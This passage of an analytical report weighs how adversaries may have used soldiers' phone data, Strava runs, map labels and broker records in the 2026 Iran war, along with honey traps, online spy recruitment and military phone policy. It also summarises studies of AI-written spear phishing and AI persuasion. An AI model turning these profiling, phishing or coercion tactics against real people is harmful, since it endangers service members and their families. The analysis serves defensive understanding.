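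The Mobile Surveillance Monitor, a research project, gave the Financial Times data on waves of SS7 requests that networks in the region had blocked. The requests began before the war and continued in its first days. Gary Miller, a researcher at Citizen Lab, said they targeted specific devices and that he could link at least some of them to an Iranian mobile operator. Miller was not an independent reviewer, because he founded the Mobile Surveillance Monitor, according to NDTV's *How Iran Used Data Roaming, Ad Tech To Track US Military Personnel*. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Gulf officials suspected Iran or its allies of using such requests to look for American personnel.

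A blocked request does not return a location, so the data shows that someone tried to find particular phones, but not that they succeeded. It is also hard to prove who was behind the requests. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* describes surveillance through operators' infrastructure as difficult to monitor and attribute, so a link to an Iranian operator is good evidence of Iranian involvement but not proof.

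SS7 tracking doesn't use consumer data from apps, advertising exchanges or data brokers, so a soldier who deleted Strava and reset the phone's advertising ID would be just as easy to find. The sender of a tracking request does need to identify the phone, usually by its number. If the Gulf requests were aimed at Americans, someone already had a list of their phones. The Duke researchers showed that brokers sell service members' mobile numbers, but the reporting doesn't connect the Gulf requests to a broker's list.

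The evidence that Iran used consumer data is much weaker. An anonymous US official told the Financial Times that they believed actors linked to Iran had misused commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. The newspaper also reported a suspicion that Iran had used advertising software to identify hotels where US government staff and contractors were staying.

This would be technically feasible. If several phones spent months at American bases and then appeared at the same hotel, that would be a clue like the group of phones at the Syrian cement factory. However, the newspaper did not publish any of the advertising data or say how the official knew about it, and the allegation rests on one or two anonymous sources.

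### The official denial

Iran and the militias it backs attacked several hotels in Iraq, Bahrain and elsewhere in the Gulf during the war, injuring some American personnel and contractors. A US official rejected "any claim suggesting data tracking played a significant role in attacks". Central Command told the Financial Times that it had taken unprecedented measures to protect its forces, but would not describe them.

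The denial is compatible with Central Command's answer to Congress. Iran could have tracked phones without using the results to choose targets, or the data could have played only a minor role. The official gave no evidence, and the military has a reason to play down a failure to protect its troops, but officials can see classified reports on the strikes that journalists cannot.

In early March, an Iranian drone hit a hotel in Bahrain and injured two Americans. A Central Command spokesperson said in May that there was no reason to believe smartphone location data had informed the attack, according to NTD's *US Troops at Risk of Being Targeted Using Phone Location Data* (2026).

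Some later accounts presented the tracking attempts as a cause of the strikes. SC Media's *Iran reportedly used telecom vulnerabilities to track U.S. military personnel* described the tracking as "leading to strikes" that injured people. But the experts had told the Financial Times that attributing specific attacks to digital surveillance would take further investigation. L'Orient Today's *Tehran allegedly tracked US phones in the Middle East* was more careful, noting that nobody had directly linked a specific attack to these methods.

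### Strava users at bases that Iran attacked

A Sky News study published in August 2026 found more than 1,300 Strava users in several countries who had recorded exercise at military sites in Central Command's region, according to Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*. They shared their workouts before and during the war, and Iran attacked many of the sites.

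At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, troops regularly posted their runs. The posts paused in March and resumed in April, with the runs now concentrated around the barracks. Fighting between the United States and Iran restarted in July, and Iran struck the base's housing, on 17 July according to the Daily Wire. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported two American deaths the next day, and Slayton later put the number at three.

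The other case concerned a Navy contractor in Manama, Bahrain's capital, where the US Fifth Fleet has its headquarters. The contractor left the base after Iran attacked it in the opening hours of the war. A few days later, Iran attacked the hotel where the contractor was staying.

Strava told Sky News that it offers privacy controls and expects people in sensitive jobs to use them. An expert at RUSI, a British defence research institute, pointed out that this way of gathering intelligence had been well documented for over eight years. Iran almost certainly knew about the method, and the study found exposure on a large scale, but neither fact shows that Iranian analysts looked at these accounts.

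### Why the order of events does not prove cause

The strongest reason to suspect that Strava mattered in Jordan is that it could have indicated whether the barracks were occupied. A satellite image shows where the barracks are but may not show whether anyone is sleeping in them. Runs that resumed in April and stayed close to the barracks suggested that people were.

However, Iran had been hitting housing long before July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post review of satellite images taken between the start of the war and 14 April. Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed what appeared to be barracks, hangars or warehouses at more than half of the American bases the Post reviewed. William Goodhind, an investigator who studies such images, said Iran had deliberately targeted accommodation at several sites to cause mass casualties.

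A simple calculation shows why this matters. The probabilities are illustrative. Suppose that, before the July attack, an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that Iran was using Strava to choose targets at the base. Suppose also that Iran would hit the housing with a probability of 90% if it was using Strava and 80% if it was not. After the attack, the chance that Iran was using Strava becomes:

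(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

The attack has hardly changed the analyst's view, because Iran often attacked barracks elsewhere too. Someone who didn't know that would see the strike following the runs as strong evidence. If Iran had rarely hit housing without such data, say with a probability of 10%, the same attack would have raised the analyst's estimate to 69%.

The overlap between Strava activity and attacks across the region has a similar problem. Large bases have more runners and are also more attractive targets. Iran would therefore have attacked many sites with Strava users even if it had never used Strava data. A better test would compare bases of similar size and importance but different amounts of public Strava activity.

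The Manama case is even weaker evidence. It would not be surprising if a search through more than 1,300 users turned up one whose hotel Iran later attacked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reported that many Iranian attacks on Gulf countries had struck hotels and residential buildings. Iran could have used the contractor's account to choose the hotel only if it had noticed that one person's move and acted on it within a few days.

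The contractor's hotel, which Slayton does not name, may not be the one that Central Command's spokesperson discussed. Airwars, which documents civilian harm in wars, quotes a US embassy statement that an attack on 1 March struck the Crowne Plaza in Manama. The Washington Post reported that this attack injured two Defense Department employees, which matches the case the spokesperson was asked about. The Crowne Plaza attack came only a day after Iran's first attack on the naval base, while the contractor's hotel came under attack "a few days later".

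Iran could have identified the Crowne Plaza as a target without phone data. The hotel was one of a handful popular with visiting American officials, and the military and the embassy often held events there, according to Defense One's *‘It sounded relentless’* (2026). The Financial Times found that a government spending database listed several contracts under which the hotel provided lodging, laundry and other services to the Defense Department.

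### What else Iran could have used

Satellite images are the main alternative explanation for strikes on bases. Iran had its own sources, but it reportedly also received intelligence from Russia, including satellite images, that helped it find American troops, ships and aircraft. Chinese companies such as MizarVision also published images of American deployments.

The order of the strikes also fits a plan based on satellite images. AP's *Iran's strikes on US bases in Middle East* (2026) found that Iran attacked air defences first, then aircraft and buildings. A satellite can photograph a radar or a parked aircraft, and phone data would add little about either.

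Soldiers who have moved into a hotel are harder to find by satellite, but people nearby can see them. Ben Ari reports in *Iran threatens Gulf hotels it says are housing US troops* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards publicly asked civilians in Gulf countries to report where American troops had gone after leaving their bases. PBS reported that hackers supporting Iran also tried to break into cameras in the region to improve Iran's missile targeting. Troops posted hotel reviews and Facebook messages while deployed, and in July Central Command's commander warned that their videos were helping Iran.

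Online maps are another source and contain some information that satellites cannot provide. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), written for Bellingcat, examined four of the largest and most heavily damaged American bases: Camp Buehring and Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, Muwaffaq Salti in Jordan, and Al Udeid in Qatar. Google Maps and other services had dozens of labels for headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points.

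Google Maps labelled the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility at Camp Buehring, and Iranian strikes destroyed all three. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters label by matching the flagpoles and layout in the satellite view to a photograph that the US military had published of soldiers outside the building. He confirmed the location of the destroyed gym using a picture that service members had given to CBS News.

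Google reviews of the gym, written by people who used it, indicated when it was busiest. An attacker who wanted to cause as many casualties as possible could use this pattern-of-life information to choose a time as well as a place.

Experts told Vandermeersch that such information could have helped Iran choose targets, but cautioned that Iran had other sources. The bases were not secret. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI said American forces had long relied on controlling the air and on strong air defences, and that Iran's missiles and drones had undermined both. Before then, a label on a gym may have seemed harmless because nobody expected a missile to reach the building.

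The match between labels and destroyed buildings has the same weakness as the match between Strava users and attacked bases. An important building is more likely both to have a label and to be hit by a missile. Bellingcat's three examples would be stronger evidence if labelled buildings had been hit much more often than unlabelled buildings of the same kind, but the examples do not test that, so this is also a case of exposure.

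Iran could have used these sources together. A satellite image could show a building, a map label could identify it as a gym, and phone data could show that people were still using it. Even an Iranian officer who had seen all three might not know whether the strike would have happened without the phone data, so the effect of that data is hard to establish even with access to the attacker's files.

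### How earlier cases compare

In July 2023 a gunman killed a former Russian submarine commander who was running in a park in Krasnodar. The victim had shared his runs publicly on Strava, and Russian media suggested that the killer had used them to learn his route. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the shooting but did not claim responsibility.

The suspicion is stronger here than in Jordan because the data fits the attack much better. A satellite image cannot show when one man goes running, but a Strava account can reveal his route and usual time. However, a killer could also have followed him from home, and a Ukrainian website had published his address and other personal details. His data was certainly exposed. It is plausible that the killer used it, and if so it may well have affected the outcome, but there is no public proof.

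On New Year's Day 2023, Ukrainian rockets hit a school building in the occupied town of Makiivka where Russia was housing newly mobilised soldiers. Russia acknowledged 89 deaths, and Ukraine initially claimed about 400. The Russian defence ministry said the main reason for the attack was that soldiers had switched on and used their phones in large numbers, despite a ban.

Several Russian military bloggers rejected this explanation. They blamed the commanders who had put so many soldiers in one unprotected building, and suggested that a drone or a local informant could have found them. The ministry also had a motive to blame the dead instead of their officers. Even if the ministry was right, the soldiers at Makiivka were probably located through the signals their phones sent to the network, not through consumer data from apps or data brokers.

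Israeli media have reported that Hamas monitored the social media accounts of tens of thousands of Israeli soldiers in the years before its attack of 7 October 2023, and that it used their posts to learn the layout of bases and how Israeli tanks work.

If these reports are accurate, this is the clearest case of an adversary exploiting soldiers' digital footprints on a large scale. The effect on the attack is harder to judge. Some attackers carried detailed maps and plans, but Hamas could also watch bases near the border directly and fly drones over them. The soldiers' posts probably helped its fighters prepare, though the public evidence does not show which parts of the attack would have failed without the posts.

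Evidence that adversaries have exploited this data is rare, partly because buying it attracts little notice. A reporter could spot the fake Strava user "Kevin D" by his implausible runs, but someone who buys location data through an ordinary company leaves no such trace on the app.

The strongest evidence that phones helped an attacker find military leaders comes from Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. Careless phone use by Iranian guards was central to Israel's hunt for commanders and nuclear scientists, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Targeted Top Iranian Leaders by Tracing their Bodyguards’ Phones*. The account drew on an Iranian intelligence inquiry, and Israeli sources confirmed most of it, as Ynet's *The weak link* notes.

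Officials on both sides describe the same method, which is unusual and makes it credible that the method worked. But Israeli intelligence reportedly hacked the guards' phones, which is very different from buying advertising data. The case shows that an attacker can find a well-protected person through less careful people nearby, but not that commercial data would have been good enough to do it.

### What has emerged since September 2026?

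The disclosures from the autumn of 2026 mostly concern exposure. In their September letter, Wyden and Harrigan asked the inspector general to search for phones at American bases in location data the government had already bought. They also asked whether the data came from personal devices. They attached a contractor's report that they said showed how easily such data could reveal movements to and from sensitive sites, and requested a reply by 2 October.

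That month, *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies* (Latchem and Neal, 2026) reported a different problem, identified in an inspector general's audit of military phone contracts. The audit found that the Pentagon had not checked whether phone companies were adequately protecting data that could reveal where troops were and whom they contacted. The armed forces had more than 568,000 wireless lines in January, so a weakness at one company could affect many people. The audit did not report that an adversary had exploited this vulnerability.

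None of the three documents, the letter, the audit and Bellingcat's November study, identified an attack guided by consumer data. The public evidence that adversaries exploited this data in the Iran war is still mainly Central Command's April answer and the anonymous claims about Iraqi Kurdistan.

### Is there any sign of AI?

None of these cases shows an adversary using AI to profile or find service members. Central Command did not mention AI in its answer, and the Financial Times did not report its use in the tracking campaigns. MizarVision does advertise AI, but for analysing images of ships, aircraft and bases.

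This is weak evidence that Iran did not use AI. A log of blocked SS7 requests shows where the requests came from, but not whether a person or a program chose the phones. A destroyed barracks reveals even less about how the attacker chose it. Investigators would need the attacker's files or software to find out.

Iran may not have needed AI for the tracking that officials suspect. An ordinary database can find a hotel with an unusual number of phones from American bases, since the task is mostly counting. Language models would be more useful for monitoring soldiers' posts, as Hamas reportedly did. Its members began following soldiers' accounts years before capable models were widely available, so they presumably had to read most of the posts themselves.

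## What can a profile be used for besides locating someone?

An adversary can use a profile to recruit, deceive, blackmail or frighten a service member. For these purposes, a person's job, debts, relatives and phone number matter more than their current location. Such details change slowly, so data too old to aim a missile may still be good enough to write a convincing email.

### The NATO experiment

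In the summer of 2018, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga joined the team playing the enemy in an allied country's military exercise. They wanted to find out how much they could learn about the soldiers online, and whether they could use that information to make the soldiers leave their positions or neglect their duties (Bay and Biteniece, 2019, *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel*).

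The team spent three to four weeks preparing. It set up Facebook pages with news about the exercise, advertised the pages to attract soldiers, and created closed groups for the soldiers to join. It also ran five fake profiles, four of which impersonated real members of the armed forces. The researchers looked up group members on social media and people-search sites, and messaged some of them. Facebook's friend suggestions helped the researchers learn who served with whom, and Instagram gave them the most up-to-date information.

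*NATO Troops Were Located, Tricked Into Disobeying Orders in Research Experiment* (2019), which relays a report by WIRED, describes researchers who identified 150 soldiers and spent $60, or 40 cents per soldier, evidently not counting several weeks of their own time. They identified every member of certain units and found the exact locations of several battalions. They also got phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment from all the soldiers they targeted with deceptive messages.

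At least two soldiers left their posts to meet a fictitious woman from the dating app Tinder, according to VOA's *Russian State Media Mocks NATO for 'Catfishing' Troops*. Janis Sarts, the centre's director, told WIRED that everybody has "a button", which might be money, a date or a family matter.

The experiment shows that this can work, but not how often. The researchers kept their methods and success rates secret for security reasons, so outsiders don't know how many soldiers they approached. Success with two out of five soldiers would be alarming, while two out of 150 would be closer to what any large group of young people might do. A soldier who slips away from a training exercise for a date might still stay at their post under fire.

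The test may understate the danger in other ways. The researchers had weeks to prepare and stored no personal data, whereas Bay and Biteniece note that a large state operation takes months. Not all the soldiers were easy to fool. The armed forces reported several of the fake pages and profiles and once circulated a warning.

Facebook removed the pages imitating the official armed forces page within two hours and the other pages after two weeks. It never removed the closed groups or the one profile of an invented person. Platforms have changed since 2018, so these times may no longer apply.

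### Fake romantic profiles

Hamas has used the same kind of lure against Israeli soldiers. In February 2020 the Israeli military announced that it had stopped an operation in which Hamas members posed as young women on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram. They said they were new immigrants to explain their poor Hebrew, and some claimed to be deaf to avoid phone calls. After befriending a soldier, they sent a link to spyware disguised as a photo-sharing app.

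AP's *Israeli Army* reports that dozens of soldiers downloaded the software. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF foils Hamas operation targeting soldiers* puts the number of compromised phones in the hundreds. The likely explanation, from Jewish News' *IDF foils Hamas honey trap operation aimed at hundreds of solders’ phones*, is that Hamas targeted hundreds of soldiers and dozens installed the software.

This was Hamas's third such attempt since 2017, and the military considered it by far the most sophisticated. The military also said it had detected the scheme early and suffered no significant breach, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. It is unclear from these accounts how Hamas chose its targets. Hamas may have needed to know little more than that they were young male soldiers with social media accounts.

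The approach also works on older and more senior people. A retired US Army officer working as a civilian at the command responsible for American nuclear forces sent classified information to someone on a dating website who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose it.

Ordinary criminals carried out some of the best-documented blackmail of service members. In 2018 American investigators described a scheme in which prisoners in South Carolina used smuggled phones to pose as women on dating sites. They exchanged intimate pictures with service members, then claimed the woman was underage and demanded money. The scheme had 442 military victims, who lost more than $560,000. The victims sent the compromising material themselves, so the blackmailers did not have to buy any secrets.

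### Recruiting spies

In November 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown disrupted pay, the US Army's intelligence chief warned soldiers about foreign agents posing as recruiters and consultants. He said adversaries were searching online for people who wanted new jobs, seemed dissatisfied or described money problems (Seck, 2025, *Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns*).

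Court records describe how Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence in the United States, used LinkedIn to find Americans with useful jobs. He looked for people who were unhappy at work or short of money. One was an Army officer at the Pentagon who had told Yeo that deployments to Afghanistan had left him traumatised. Yeo paid the officer at least $2,000 to write a report.

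Yeo also advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs. About 90% came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. A recruiter who gets people to send in their own profiles has less need for a data broker, and a CV is likely to be more accurate than a broker's guess about someone's occupation.

In another case, a foreign contact approached a US Army intelligence analyst through a freelance work website shortly after the analyst received a top-secret clearance. The analyst sold documents for about $42,000, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. The timing does not prove that the contact knew about the clearance.

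Security services see many more approaches than courts do. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. Most of those approaches presumably failed.

Not every spying case belongs in this category. *US Army member arrested in UK over allegations of spying for Russia* (Matishak, 2026) reports that British police arrested a US soldier in November 2026 on suspicion of spying for Russia. The authorities did not say whether anyone had recruited him online.

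### Pressure on families

During the 2026 war, service members and their families received threats by email, text message and social media. Military Times' *Scary and silencing* (2026) reported that some messages included spouses' and children's names, home addresses and schools. Some seemed to be based on a service member's suspected role in a particular operation.

This account comes from Sarah Streyder, who runs a non-profit for military families. She said the threats appeared to come from people connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had reached families in at least three branches of the armed forces. She also said members of the Guards had gone to hotels in a Gulf country and asked about American guests. The families declined to speak to the newspaper, so it could not check the details with them.

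Two US Navy notices support part of Streyder's account. In April, *Threat Awareness and Cyber Hygiene Recommendations During Operation EPIC FURY* (Department of the Navy, 2026) warned of an ongoing campaign of deceptive messages meant to influence Navy personnel and their families psychologically and get them to open malicious files. In August, *EPIC VIGILANCE* (Department of the Navy, 2026) described direct threats and doxing, the publication of someone's personal information to harm them. It told personnel to remove details of their Navy connection and daily routines from social media because adversaries were "actively mining this data".

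The Navy's official claim of exploitation is more direct than Central Command's statement that it had received reports about location data. But the Navy did not name the adversary or give an example that outsiders could check. Neither the Navy nor Streyder said that any of the information came from a data broker.

The source of a threat is also easy to misjudge. In February 2015, five American military wives received death threats from a group that called itself the CyberCaliphate and claimed to support Islamic State. Three years later, the Associated Press reported evidence that the senders were Russian hackers.

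Another case from 2015 shows that consumer records can supply the names for such threats. A hacker from Kosovo stole customer data from an American online retailer and picked out about 1,300 military and government personnel. Islamic State supporters published the list and encouraged attacks on the people named. A US court sentenced the hacker to 20 years in prison. A list bought from a broker could serve the same purpose as the stolen data.

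In Ukraine, Russian forces combined messages to families with artillery. Liam Collins, a US Army colonel, described how Ukrainian soldiers received texts saying they were "surrounded and abandoned". Minutes later, their families received texts saying their son was dead, and many called or texted him to check. Russian forces then shelled the place where they detected a large group of phones. To use this tactic, an attacker must match soldiers' phone numbers with those of their families, but doesn't need to know anything about anyone's personality. Collins did not explain how the Russians got the numbers.

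### How much does AI improve phishing?

Phishing means sending a message that tricks people into opening a harmful link or file, or giving away a password. Spear phishing uses details about a particular person to make the message more believable. Writing such messages used to take time, so attackers reserved them for valuable targets.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI system that looked people up online and wrote each of them a phishing email. Of those who received the AI system's emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person edited the AI's work and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

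The large gap between 12% and 54% does not measure the effect of personal details alone, because the ordinary emails came from an existing collection and may also have been less well written. The four groups averaged only about 25 people each, so the 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

In other studies, click rates for phishing emails without personal details varied widely. In 2025 Reuters and Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Under 2% clicked on a request to update a password, but almost 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Knowing where someone works may therefore be enough to write an effective phishing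 email. A message about leave or housing allowances, for example, could interest most people on a military base without including any personal details.

Personalising an email helps an attacker more when the target is one particular person than when anyone in a group will do. Suppose that 11% of people click on a generic email and 54% on a personalised one, and that each person decides independently. If the attacker emails a unit of 50 people and needs only one click, the chance of success is 1 − 0.89⁵⁰, or 99.7%, with the generic email. Personalisation could hardly improve on that. If the attacker needs one particular officer to click, personalisation raises the chance from 11% to 54%. Even after a click, security software may still block the attack.

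None of these experiments tested serving soldiers as a group. Soldiers receive warnings that students and pensioners do not, but they are also used to official messages that require a quick response.

### Does personalisation make people change their minds?

Persuading a soldier that a war is pointless is harder than getting someone to click a link, which takes only a moment's inattention. The evidence that personal data helps with persuasion is mixed.

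In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its position were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. If the human had a 50% chance of moving a participant, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%. Without the personal information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than the humans.

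The 81% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, found that personalisation made little difference. It tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual changed people's attitudes by less than one additional percentage point on average. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%.

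The larger study is the better guide to the average effect, and it suggests an adversary would gain more from a better model than from a more detailed profile. Both studies measured opinions on political questions shortly after a conversation, so neither shows whether AI could make a soldier desert. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study also supplied their own details, whereas an adversary relying on brokers would have demographic data that is often wrong. A message written for the wrong sort of person might put the reader off.

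Propaganda does not always require a profile. In *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* (Nieberg), an interviewee described clips in which people say they do not want to die in pointless wars, and attributed much of the material to foreign sources. Anyone can make one such video and show it to thousands of families. How much these videos affect morale is unknown.

AI-made faces and voices could also make fake friends and romantic partners more convincing. *That's not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) describes a campaign to warn troops and veterans about criminals who use such faces and voices. Hamas would hardly need its excuses about deafness and poor Hebrew today, since software can imitate a voice and a language model can write fluent Hebrew.

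### Which broker fields matter most?

Contact details are probably the most useful. All of these operations needed a way to reach the target, such as an email address or mobile number, and brokers sell both for a few cents.

Family links and home addresses matter most for threats. A message that names a child's school is frightening even if the sender cannot harm anyone. The Duke researchers bought children's ages and sexes but not their names or schools, so a sender would have to find those elsewhere.

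Debt matters more for recruitment. Yeo looked for people with money problems, and the Army's intelligence chief warned of the same tactic. Deseret News (2026) reported a survey that found financial strain among many active-duty families, so a recruiter would have plenty of candidates. A credit rating could help a recruiter decide whom to approach first, but it does not show whether someone would betray their country, and most people in debt would not. Yeo learned about his targets' troubles by talking to them.

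Debt is less useful for blackmail, which requires a secret. The US government already checks the finances of people with security clearances, so threatening to reveal their debts may have little effect. Most of the health conditions in the Duke data, such as asthma and migraine, would not embarrass many people either. Knowing about them could still help a fraudster write a believable message about a prescription or an unpaid medical bill.

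The evidence against brokers is also strongest for fraud. In 2021 the American data broker Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million after admitting that employees had sold consumer data to people running scams, many of them aimed at the elderly. The victims were civilians, but brokers also market veterans as generous. *Data Brokers, Military Personnel, and National Security Risks* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) quotes one broker telling potential customers that they could already see veterans "opening up their wallet".

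There is no comparable public case of a foreign service buying data from a broker and using it to coerce a service member. Sherman and colleagues say a buyer could use the data for blackmail and coercion, but they did not observe either. GAO's scenario, in which a criminal uses details of a child's school and activities to win the child's trust, is also hypothetical.

A profile can also be used for blackmail, though the closest precedent involves a civilian. In 2021 a senior official of the Catholic Church in the United States resigned after The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available and nominally anonymous location data to link his phone to the gay dating app Grindr. The Pillar published its findings, but a foreign intelligence service with the same information about a military officer could have kept it private and threatened to reveal it unless the officer cooperated.

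## What do armed forces tell their members to do, and do they comply?

The Pentagon issued its main order on devices that reveal their users' locations on 3 August 2018, about six months after the news about Strava's heatmap. News organisations differ on its scope. Slayton wrote that it banned troops and civilian staff from using geolocation features on their work or personal devices. Baldor (2018), in *Pentagon restricts use of fitness trackers, other devices*, reported that it applied at sensitive bases and in certain high-risk war zones, and did not ban the devices themselves.

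The order itself, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services* (2018), is narrower than Slayton's summary. It prohibits Defense Department personnel from using geolocation features on personal and government devices in "operational areas". A Pentagon spokeswoman described these in *Pentagon Bars Troops from Using GPS-Tracking Devices While Deployed* (2018) as places where troops have a specific mission, such as the American campaigns against Islamic State and in Afghanistan.

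Even in an operational area, the commander responsible for the region can allow personal devices after an OPSEC survey, and government devices if the mission requires them. Everywhere else, the order leaves commanders to weigh the risk, train their people and match restrictions to each place's sensitivity. So a sergeant who records a run at a base in the United States doesn't break the order unless a local commander has added a rule. The same is probably true at the American bases in Germany, where reporters tracked phones from the barracks to supermarkets and bars.

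### Rules for social media

The Pentagon's instruction on official social media accounts comes from its public affairs office. GAO found that the instruction did not mention the office that oversees OPSEC.

The services add their own rules for personal accounts. According to Navy Times' *US Navy releases new social media guidelines for service members* (2025), sailors and Marines had to make clear that their opinions were not official, but could show their rank and photos of themselves in uniform under certain conditions. These rules mainly protect the Navy's reputation. A profile that shows a sailor's rank and uniform makes the sailor easy to find. In August 2026, the Navy issued a notice telling personnel to remove details of their connection to the Navy from social media.

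The U.S. Army has concentrated on its own accounts. In December 2025, *Army Directive 2025-25 (Streamlining and Clarifying Army Social Media Use for Organizations)* (2025) limited official accounts to commands with public affairs staff. Sampson (2026), in *Army orders mass shutdown of official social media accounts*, reported that the following summer the Army let fewer than 30 organisations keep their accounts and gave commanders 30 days to remove the rest.

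The U.S. Army's announcement, *US Army optimizes digital footprint to enhance communication* (2026), describes the change as consolidating thousands of unit pages, partly to reduce operational risk. Sampson wrote that bases were not on the list, but the announcement includes "designated Army installations", so some bases apparently keep their accounts. The directive does not restrict soldiers' personal accounts.

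### Central Command's rising restrictions

U.S. Central Command does not ban personal smartphones in the Middle East. In written answers to Congress, the command (2026) cited a policy letter of 4 December 2025. Task & Purpose links the letter to the build-up of forces before the war with Iran. The command directs personnel to turn off geolocation when they don't need it, review their privacy settings from time to time and limit what they share publicly.

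The letter also restricts geolocation more tightly as the force protection condition, the US military's scale of alert for attacks on its people and bases, rises. The highest level is Delta. Central Command's commander ordered all Delta measures across the region on 28 February 2026, the day the war began.

The command did not tell Congress what each level forbids. The Pentagon has shown Congress other policies on commercial location data, but lawmakers could not quote them because they are controlled documents, according to a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular run or photo broke the rules.

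Following the guidance may not be enough because, according to the guidance itself, turning off geolocation on commercial products does not always disable it fully. In April 2026, more than seven years after the Pentagon banned geolocation on government phones in operational areas, Central Command was still moving government phones to a system that could switch off location services completely. It expected to finish on 6 May. The command still has to rely on owners to turn off location services on personal phones.

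### What GAO's auditors found

In an audit released in November 2025, GAO examined what five offices under the defence secretary had done about data that outsiders can obtain. The offices handle intelligence and security, policy, research and engineering, information technology, and public affairs. It also examined ten parts of the department: the five military services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

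GAO wrote four hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the danger, including the one about the aircraft carrier. GAO's investigators found slides about an international military exercise on an online forum, and in a second scenario, an adversary could combine such material with photos and manuals to copy equipment or find its weaknesses. In a third, a press release announces when and where an official will speak at a conference, the official's spouse posts a photo from the hotel lobby, and a fake QR code for registration leads to a malicious website.

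In three of the four scenarios, one of the clues comes from an official press release. That clue would stay online even if an order stopped every soldier from posting.

Three of the five offices had issued policies on the problem, but GAO found the policies narrow. For example, a rule against handling sensitive official information through personal email did not cover a service member who used a private account to book a hotel for an official trip. The other two offices, the policy office and the research office, had issued nothing relevant.

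Officials also disagreed about which office was responsible. One who worked on mission assurance (keeping essential military functions running) did not see how digital footprints could make a mission fail, and referred GAO to the information technology office. An official there referred GAO to the intelligence and security office. Officials said the department had left the problem to individual units, such as a ship preparing for departure. A ship's commander can talk to the crew about the risk but has no influence over data brokers.

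The officials said they had not worked together on digital profiles because they did not think the subject matched the defence secretary's January 2025 priorities. GAO noted that they had not taken the necessary action before then either.

Training was more common than policy. Of the 36 training documents GAO received, 24 dealt with digital profiles, 19 of them in OPSEC training. GAO's analysts looked for terms such as "social media" and "online", so these numbers count documents that mention the subject and don't measure whether anyone learned or changed anything. Cyber Command could not show that it had given any of the security training GAO asked about.

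The Pentagon also requires assessments in four areas: OPSEC, force protection, insider threats and mission assurance. Only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had done all four. The Army, the Air Force and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had done only OPSEC assessments. Cyber Command and the two intelligence agencies could not show that they had done the assessments. The Navy and the Space Force had done none and blamed a lack of resources.

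The Marine Corps did such an assessment at one of its air stations in October 2024 and identified public affairs and social media as critical issues.

GAO made 12 recommendations. Three were for a senior Pentagon security committee to review policies, improve cooperation and check training. One was for better training at Cyber Command, and the other eight were for particular services and agencies to do the assessments they had not done.

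The Pentagon agreed with 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly agreed with the other, on reviewing policies. It argued that it has limited authority over what its people do in their private lives, away from its premises and on their own devices. GAO replied that "a malicious actor does not care who releases the data", and noted that officials had not asked the department's lawyers what the legal limits were. GAO lists all 12 as open on its web page for the audit, meaning it has not yet confirmed what the Pentagon has done about them.

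### Russia's ban on phones

A 2019 Russian law barred service members from carrying gadgets that have cameras or can connect to the internet, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. A decree of May 2020 made it a grave disciplinary offence to carry devices that can record or transmit locations while on duty. According to Interfax (2020), the decree applied to personnel in armed conflicts, peace operations and counterterrorism operations abroad. Despite the ban, soldiers at Makiivka were using their phones before the deadly strike of 2023, according to the Russian defence ministry.

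A Russian officer told Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Last call* (2024) that the ban was hard to enforce because offenders had to go before a military court. Commanders usually just confiscated the phones. In August 2024 Russia adopted a law that allows up to ten days' detention for soldiers in Ukraine who have internet-connected devices that can transmit their location. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's State Duma passes law punishing soldiers for using internet-connected smartphones* (2024), the law also punishes soldiers who break bans on revealing online who serves in the armed forces.

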